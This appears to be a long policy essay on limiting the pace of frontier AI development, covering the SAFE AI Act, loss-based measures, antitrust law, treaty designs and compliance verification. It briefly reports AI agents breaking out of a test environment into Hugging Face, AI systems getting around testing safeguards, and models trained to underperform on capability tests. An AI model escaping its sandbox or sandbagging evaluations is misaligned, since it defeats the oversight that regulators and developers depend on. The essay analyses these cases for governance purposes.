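The SAFE AI Act is the first bill in Congress that would let the government limit the pace of AI development. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would allow CAISI, the federal testing centre, to make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

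The bill would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. In the earlier example, they would examine A before it helped build B. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a description that fits the Hugging Face break-in well.

Whether the power to limit growth would restrain the race depends on decisions the bill leaves to CAISI. The draft has companies specify their own bounds, so CAISI would have to be willing to reject loose ones. If it accepted a different bound from each company, the fastest company would still set the pace. The bill's timing is also a weakness. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, which is how long the entire takeoff takes at full speed in Gan's main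 scenario.

The bill has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and is still open for comment. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promotes civil penalties, outside checks and emergency powers, and does not mention limiting growth. The sponsors may expect safety checks to win votes more easily than a speed limit.

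### How to measure the pace

A limit on growth needs a unit of measurement, and in November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Pachocki published the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that each company adopt the same limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's loss curve and raised objections.

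Loss is useful because researchers can use it to forecast how capable a model will be. But it does not reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a higher loss, about 0.902, and scored 149. A law that banned any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

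Developers could also change the loss figure by adjusting the training mix or the format of the test. A limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Because each company measures loss on its own code, outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the loss values.

Kaplan therefore favours using several measures at once: general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how the company divides its computing power, which an auditor would need to know to enforce minimum shares.

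Capability tests also have problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A developer might also train a model to do badly on tests where a high score would trigger stricter limits. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by training the model on the tested tasks and by searching the company's research records for evidence of it.

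Even good access to a company does not settle how much AI is speeding up its research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators tried to judge this with extensive access to Anthropic, but much of what they saw and could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative because it said the evidence could accelerate other developers. A regulator could demand to see such evidence, but it could not publish its reasons for a penalty without helping the leading developer's rivals, and a company could dispute those reasons in court.

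OpenAI and Anthropic also differ on who should apply the measure. Pachocki wants each company to adopt the limits and judge for itself when it may cross them, much as OpenAI's blueprint for evaluations leaves release decisions to the developer. Amodei wants thresholds set by law. Companies can adopt their own limits more quickly, but such limits have the same weakness as any pledge in Gan's model, because each developer gains by interpreting them more loosely than the others do.

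### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Developers could make a binding agreement among themselves to slow development, but such an agreement might be illegal. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and customers who pay for the best available model could regard a coordinated delay as such a restriction. Safety is not an automatic defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The EU's treaties expressly prohibit agreements that limit "technical development", with an exception for some that benefit consumers.

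Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, and within ten days four AI companies were facing a lawsuit. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit accuses them of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Friendly public remarks do not prove an agreement, but a company's lawyers will still advise it to avoid discussing speed with rivals, because plaintiffs who win such cases can recover three times their losses.

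Acting alone, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, is legally safest for a company but achieves the least. Companies can also cooperate narrowly, for example by sharing test methods and incident reports without discussing release dates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debates whether existing law already protects such cooperation or whether the agencies need to issue clearer guidance. A company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, but a favourable answer does not prevent private lawsuits.

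AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow them to coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that seek regulation and exemptions at the same time. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead. Such suspicion is reasonable, because an exemption would let the leading companies choose a pace that suited them and kept newcomers behind.

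If the government sets the limit, the companies don't need an agreement with one another. They can lobby for the law together, since US antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to government. A statute such as the SAFE AI Act therefore avoids most of the legal risk and answers much of Karpf's objection.

### Whether the delay is worth its cost

Any limit on speed delays the benefits of better models along with the dangers. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. How much the public loses depends on the type of limit. A company that must devote 70% of its computing power to customers would still serve them with its existing models, possibly more cheaply, and they would miss only the improvements.

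Gan's figures show that the case for delay depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is. In the main scenario, a common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by a year raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to 53%. That gain would justify the delay even if waiting halved the value of everything AI would bring. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is only 10%, the first month of delay improves the odds by 0.63%, so waiting makes sense only if it loses less than that share of the benefits. At either level of risk, the case for delay is stronger if a catastrophe would also destroy what people already have.

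Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how fast AI affects society. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Stronger cyber defences, for instance, help against a careless developer in any country, and building them doesn't require measuring the pace of research.

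Their view suits harms that spread as people adopt AI, such as fraud or job losses, because slow adoption gives institutions time to respond. It is less reassuring about models inside a developer's laboratory. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment, before any customer had adopted them for that work. A company can also use a new model to build its successor without waiting for society to adapt. Resilience could have limited the damage from the break-in, but it would not have slowed the research that produced the agents.

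## International agreements that would add to product rules

An American law limiting the pace of AI development would bind American companies, and the EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers mainly when they sell models in Europe. A developer based elsewhere that sells in neither market can ignore both laws. An agreement between states could close this gap, because each government has power over the companies and data centres in its territory, wherever those companies sell.

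An agreement also changes how much a country loses by restraining its developers. Suppose a law delays two of the three developers in Gan's model by a year but doesn't apply to the third because it works in another country. The third developer's chance of winning the prize rises from 33% to 55%, and each of the others drops to 22%. If all three wait a year, their chances don't change. A government that fears losing the lead to a rival country may therefore accept a joint delay that it would not impose alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could slow down alone for about a year before Chinese developers caught up, which is a rough limit on what national law can achieve.

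If countries behave like the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a treaty between them may only have to assure each that the other is complying. But if the danger is small relative to the gains from leading, the treaty also needs a penalty for violations.

### Five kinds of agreement

| Agreement | Problem it addresses | Parties | Obligation | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing standards | Countries test models differently or not at all | National AI institutes | Use common tests and accept each other's results | None beyond national law |
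| International institution | No body responds to dangers that cross borders | UN members | Not yet defined; the institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states | None proposed |
| Certified national regimes | Developers can work where rules are weak | States that export or import advanced chips | Regulate frontier developers to an agreed standard | Loss of chip imports |
| Paced development | No country wants to slow down alone | At least the United States and China | Keep to a common limit on speed | The other side resumes its own development |
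| Prepared halt | Governments could not stop development quickly if they had to | Every country able to train frontier models | Build the means to stop, and stop when the parties agree | Undecided, possibly chip controls |

### Shared testing standards

Under mutual recognition agreements, the EU already accepts certain test results and certificates from testing bodies in countries such as the United States and Japan, for instance for telecommunications equipment. A similar agreement on AI would let the AI Office rely on an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Common tests could also become the basis for European harmonised standards, and a developer that followed those standards would be presumed to comply with the requirements they cover.

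The national institutes can build on an existing network. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists its members as the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore, Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU AI Office. China was not a member. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the British institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Britain is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help governments that cannot test frontier models themselves.

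Shared tests protect safety work because they make it harder for a developer to gain time by choosing the country with the easiest tests. But they also remove delays, which may make releases faster. If three regulators each ran a test of 20 business days, one after another, testing would take twelve weeks, compared with four if they all accepted the same test.

### The Finnish and Norwegian initiative

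On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway joined other governments in publishing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to develop safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

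Much of the appeal's proposal would extend the AI Act's duties to other countries, since Article 55 already requires model evaluations and incident reports. The meetings triggered by capability thresholds would be new. If governments shared the forecasts that companies make under the Code of Practice, the proposed institution could convene states before a model reached the next tier of risk, while they could still agree to delay it. The institution could not order a delay itself, because the appeal proposes neither that power nor any penalty.

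The appeal also focuses on release, as product law does. Its signatories mention AI systems that circumvented testing safeguards and gained access to real systems, but a test before deployment does not prevent a break-in during that test. They want the tests to be mandatory but address that request to companies, which cannot bind their rivals.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Constraints could go further than the appeal does, but the proposal has no published treaty text.

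### Chips in return for certified rules

Belfield models a proposal for AI on the nuclear regime. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return they gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield's International AI Agency would harmonise national rules for frontier AI, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar any state without a certified regime from importing the most advanced AI chips.

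The national regimes would start with duties similar to the EU's and become stricter. At first, a developer would notify its government of a planned frontier training run, as the AI Act already requires for models meant for the EU market. Later, it would also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear plant operators prepare. Eventually it might need permission to start. Regulators could also refuse to authorise a release until the company had run more tests or added safeguards. Approval before training and before release would be the main additions to European product rules.

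Chips are a promising reward because few companies can supply them. Belfield notes that each item on the international control list for nuclear dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. A country that lost its imports would keep the chips it had but soon fall behind. If its rivals' computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, and it started with the same amount, it would have half as much as they did after six months and an eighth after 18. Unlike a fine, losing imports directly lowers a developer's chance of winning the race. It also affects every other user of advanced chips in the country, so the government has a reason to enforce the rules.

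But the reward gives little leverage over the two countries where it matters most. The United States has the leading chip designers and would help to decide who may import their products. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China may buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence but has ordered few because it is developing its own chips. Bessent thinks the Chinese are probably "many years behind". The reward would work better on countries that want to host data centres and have no chip industry, and it could stop developers from moving there to escape stricter rules.

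Belfield also assumes that growth in training compute will continue to drive progress, and concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms replaced it as the main driver. This has partly happened. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, but Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than that to train. An agency that certified regimes with this threshold would leave most of those models unregulated. The threat of losing chips would remain stronger than the threshold, because developers still need computing power for research and for serving customers.

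### A model that never reaches Europe

A hypothetical example shows what certification would add. A developer outside the EU imports its chips and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its staff use the model to build a successor, and during an internal test the model breaks into a Dutch company's computers. The developer then sells the model only in its home country, and nobody in the EU uses it or its output.

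| Step | AI Act alone | Certification agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Plans the training run | No duty to notify | Notifies the national regulator and submits a risk assessment; may need approval |
| Trains the model | No duty to assess or secure it | Meets the national security standard; the data centre reports its use |
| Uses it to build a successor | No duties | Duties only if the agreed standard covers internal use |
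| Breaks into the Dutch company | No duty to inform the AI Office | Reports the incident if the agreed standard requires it |
| Sells the model at home | No duties | Shares test results; the regulator can require more safeguards first |
| Ignores its duties | No EU sales for the Commission to stop | National penalties; if the government does not enforce the rules, the country can lose its certificate and its chip imports |

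Dutch prosecutors could investigate the break-in as a crime, but the AI Office would have little power over the developer because it has not placed anything on the EU market. Under the agreement, duties begin where the developer trains the model, and the home government must enforce them to keep importing chips.

How much this achieves depends on what the agency requires for certification. If it certified any country that copied the AI Act, the dispute over whether the rules cover internal models would spread to those countries. Belfield's notifications and risk assessments avoid part of this problem because they come before training, but the agency would also have to require rules for internal use. Even then, a developer could work as fast as it liked if its regulator approved its training runs promptly.

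### Agreements about speed

*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes paced development, which requires a limit on the speed of development. An agreement could set this limit in any of the ways proposed for US law, such as capping the share of computing power used for capability research or setting a minimum age for models that assist with it. Product rules could supply evidence for pacing decisions. Evaluations already help determine whether a company may sell a model, and similar ones could determine when developers in every participating country may train the next one. If one side cheated, the other's most obvious response would be to resume its own development, which would punish the cheating but also restart the race.

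Which country gains from a limit on AI development depends on the form of the limit. Suppose country A has four times as much computing power as country B. If each may use 5% of its computing power for capability research, A still does four times as much research as B and will probably keep its lead. If instead both may develop models only up to a set level of capability, B can catch up with A at that ceiling. The leader will therefore prefer a percentage limit, while the follower will prefer a ceiling. A ceiling also does more to reduce the reward for being first, because rivals can reach the same level while the leader waits.

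Countries could also stop competing with each other by building models together. Belfield describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs at secure shared facilities. This would largely end competition between the participants, but not with countries outside the partnership. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high under a US national project. Belfield thinks an allied project could be safer and less adversarial than a national one.

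### A halt prepared in advance

The research agenda favours eventually halting the development and deployment of frontier AI worldwide until researchers have justified confidence that they can continue without catastrophe, which could take decades. Before the halt, governments would build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI whenever they decided to. Governments that disagree about whether a halt is necessary could still agree to build the switch, because the same monitoring and controls would help against terrorism and other threats to national security.

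Existing product rules contain some parts of an off switch, such as advance notice of large training runs and the Commission's power to withdraw a dangerous model. Governments would also need notice of large training runs in every country, whether or not the developer planned to sell the model, and the power to stop training and internal use as well as sales. The emergency halt in the proposed SAFE AI Act could provide this power in the United States. The penalty for a country that refused to stop is undecided. The research agenda lists the use of chip controls to maintain a long moratorium as an open question.

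*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* acknowledges that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits. It also gives a medium rating to the risk of locking the world into a harmful state, such as a global authoritarian regime. Developers who expect a halt at a certain capability also have a reason to reach that capability quickly, just as they would have a reason to hurry before a pause announced in advance. Giving governments the ability to halt development at any time would weaken this incentive, because nobody could know how much time was left.

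### What employees and governments have put in writing

Employees of frontier developers have also called for a way to slow down. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, they published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and their employers did not commit to one.

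OpenAI supported the idea as a company, saying in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that, according to Altman, the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The employees' letter is further evidence that people at the frontier would welcome a common rule, although signing it required little of them.

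After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the United States and China both published commitments to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The channel could prevent one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but neither commitment limits what developers may build.

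The Finnish and Norwegian appeal to explore a global institution has broad support but commits nobody to a treaty. Leaders and ministers of 20 countries signed the original version, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Four days later, 26 countries had signed, still without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

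In a declaration in Paris on 9 November, some of the largest AI companies joined governments and researchers in pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). The declaration is a form of shared safety minimum, but it is voluntary, like the White House Accord.

### What leaders have only said

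Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Even so, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails. Trump gave no details of them.

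The most specific claim about the meeting came from Bessent, who said on television the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. He first applied this to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions, a much narrower commitment. The evidence for the agreement is his spoken account. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. Even a binding version would govern how armies use AI and leave companies free to develop it as fast as before. In the same interview, Bessent said American developers needed to keep their technological lead, and days before the summit the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips.

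American officials distinguish between talking to China and accepting international rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, supports dialogue but wrote in September that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). This position rules out an agency like Belfield's for now. It leaves room for a bilateral deal between the United States and China, the two countries that an agreement on pace would need most.

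The G20 is also where Britain hopes to reach an agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

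The compact is still an aim, with no agreed text, parties or penalties. Burnham warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction, but none of the four guardrails limits the pace of development. The demands for openness and independent checks would extend duties that the EU already imposes, and the United States may find them easier to accept than a new institution. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block even these demands.

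According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Belfield's plan would start with national regimes and then create an agency to harmonise them. Britain's approach avoids holding its companies to stricter rules than their competitors, but if the talks fail, the country will still have no dedicated AI law. Under Belfield's plan, each country would have working rules even if no treaty followed.

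## Checking compliance between countries

Whether countries begin with national laws or a treaty, each will want to know that the others are keeping to the agreed pace. A country that can't see its rivals' progress may lose its lead without warning, and one that expects not to be caught has a reason to cheat.

### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh built their model for two competing firms, but they think it might also describe the United States and China. In one version, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, L, until the firm deploys them.

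Suppose both firms are pacing, so they advance at the speed of safety, g, and one secretly switches to the maximum speed of 1. If its rival takes a time L to notice and keeps pacing until then, the cheat gains a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't go faster than 1 either, so it never closes the gap. The cheat earns higher profits until a disaster ends the game. A longer lag means a larger permanent lead, which makes retaliation a weaker threat.

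The lag, L, matters only if the danger of racing lies between the model's two cutoffs. In that range, the firms can sustain pacing only if L is no longer than a critical value, L*. Below the lower cutoff they can't sustain pacing however short the lag is, and above the upper cutoff the danger alone deters them from racing.

Racing by both firms also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so good information makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

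With the values from the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, g = ½), a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, L* is 0.61 in the model's units of time. If the hazard is 0.6, L* falls to 0.09. So firms that perceive a hazard one-third lower must detect cheating about seven times as fast.

A regulator that examines models only at release sees them after the full lag between development and release. METR estimated this lag at about two months inside frontier companies, and a government that wanted to hide a model could make it much longer. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators work inside companies and report on models before release.

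### How long there is to catch a breach

The time available for catching a breach shrinks during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumes development on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts a year later catches up in 8.6 months, although the visible gap has not changed. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

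Inspections can deter cheating without catching every breach. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other side finds out too late, and 1 if the other side finds out in time and both race. If q is the chance of discovery in time, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2q, which is no better than complying once q reaches about 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must work faster to maintain that chance, which costs more.

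| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Average time to discovery needed for deterrence | Worth the cost to both countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the countries never sign. A two-month delay in responding to a discovery shortens the agreement to 10.9 months. Matched safety research in both countries extends it to 25.5 months by making cooperation more valuable. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

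The window shrinks because computing power grows, but the dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. At the minimum level of deterrence, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time, and few governments would accept those odds. Gan also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. Yet in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts after resuming.

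The threat to resume racing must also be believable. In Gan's main scenario, where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than race. Resuming becomes the better choice only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### What inspectors could see

To check compliance with a limit on how fast developers advance AI, countries must agree to let others monitor the development itself. An inspector can check a toy without the manufacturer's consent by buying one and sending it to a laboratory. But an AI developer would breach the limit inside a data centre, perhaps in a rival country, and may never sell the resulting model. If it does, tests can reveal what the model can do, but not when the developer trained it or whether it helped to build another model.

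**Chip registers** would show who holds advanced chips and where. Belfield proposes giving each chip a unique identity, recording every transfer, and auditing chips at random. A register does not show what a chip is computing, and it misses chips that were never registered. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar describes checks on exported chips that governments could introduce in about a year.

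Smuggling is the obvious weakness of a register. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026). Newsweek (*Jensen Huang hearing*, December 2026) reported that Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls and that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by the company. The testimony is good evidence that smuggling occurs, since Nvidia has little to gain from saying so, but it does not show how many chips are missing.

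**Data-centre inspections** can easily establish that chips are off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of chips stacked on a table instead of in server racks. Inspectors would find it harder to check that running chips are serving customers and not training a new model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors on site continuously. It would also allow limits on how fast chips exchange data, because large-scale training needs much more communication between chips than serving customers does. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

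Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe devices that would make such shutdowns less necessary. Network taps intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors measure signals such as power use. Operators could add some of these devices to existing data centres, but engineers must solve technical and security problems before rivals could rely on them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a monitoring system made from off-the-shelf parts. The system would keep confidential data on site, but guards and inspectors would have to ensure that nobody tampered with it.

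None of these devices can monitor a data centre that inspectors don't know about. A related draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, acknowledges that this problem is very important but sets it aside as more political than technical. IFP would leave the search for hidden data centres to intelligence agencies, which could use satellite images and infrared sensors and compare chip production with known data centres.

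**Records of training runs** can show how a developer produced a model. A full record contains the training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, so an inspector can repeat part of the run and compare results. A brief log of each job's purpose is much weaker evidence because an operator could probably fake it. Even a full record covers only the runs the developer declares, and it contains secrets that no company wants a foreign rival to see.

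*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a way to protect those secrets. Both countries would examine and approve one special data centre, which would process the records without revealing them. According to the paper, such checks appear possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Some components already exist. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* gives the example of Nvidia chips that can prove to an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates.

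**Outside evaluators** with an employee's access can see unreleased models and read about research that metering would not detect. The AI Futures Project thinks that such evaluators, backed by a government's power to punish, would be enough to enforce a domestic law. An international agreement is harder to enforce, because the United States and China would first have to agree on who the evaluators are, and a government could move the forbidden work to a team the evaluators never meet. The method is ready for use inside a cooperative company, since METR already has this kind of access at Anthropic, but it has not been tested between rival states.

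Whistle-blowers could reveal any kind of breach, including a secret data centre or a hidden algorithm. Baker and colleagues think whistle-blower programmes are simple, have precedents and are ready to use. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. An employee of an American company who reports a breach risks their career, while someone in a secret state programme may risk prison. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions, but nobody knows how well this would work against people who had prepared to lie.

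*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. By IFP's count, barely 50 people in the world work on verification technology. Without better tools, governments that wanted a reliable agreement soon would need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns, so a plan to pace development could turn into a pause.

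### Better algorithms leave few traces

The largest gap in all of the hardware methods is that they do not detect algorithmic progress. A researcher can find a better training method in small experiments, and the discovery may fit in a short document. Chip registers and power meters would show nothing unusual. A treaty that monitored only chips would therefore miss what Kaplan considers the main source of recent progress.

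Better algorithms also make forbidden training runs easier to hide, because the runs need fewer chips. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Suppose a forbidden model takes 10,000 chips to train today. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as one estimate suggests, a developer could train it in the same time with about 1,700 chips after a year and fewer than 300 after two. Algorithms might improve more slowly under an agreement that restricted experiments, but inspectors would still have to look for smaller and smaller projects.

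The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement would make all AI research public. Publication would discourage secret capability research, because anyone could use the results, and make unexplained progress easier to spot. It would also give every country the best methods, so a state would need fewer chips to break the agreement. Evaluators and whistle-blowers are still the most direct way to discover research that a developer has not published.

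### Whether restraint hands over the lead

The most serious objection to slowing down is that rivals will use the time to take the lead. They were not far behind in late 2026. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). These figures leave out unreleased models, so the leading companies' advantage is probably larger.

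Followers make part of their progress by distilling the leaders' models, which means training their own models on the leaders' outputs. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

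Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

This dispute matters because the AI Futures Project argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and weaker models and algorithms to steal. The group therefore estimates that China would take about a year to catch up, even though it puts the American lead at only four to eight months.

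Gan's model shows what has to be true for that estimate to hold. When the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, and must increasingly rely on its own research. Let u be the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace and its own research speed stays constant, it catches up in

lead × (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

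The table applies this formula to several leads.

| Lead when the leader stops | Copied share of progress that makes catching up take a year | Catch-up time if 80% is copied | Catch-up time if 40% is copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 98% | 6 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 94% | 8 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 12 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 16 months | 10 months |

The AI Futures Project is right that slowing the leader slows anyone who copies it, but the United States could safely slow down for a full year only if its lead is fairly long or Chinese developers copy very heavily. With a lead of only three months, copying would have to supply nearly all Chinese progress. Nobody has measured that share. Reuters' sources close to Chinese developers say distillation is only one factor among several. If so, the United States may have much less than a year, though Chinese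 developers can also copy published research and stolen code.

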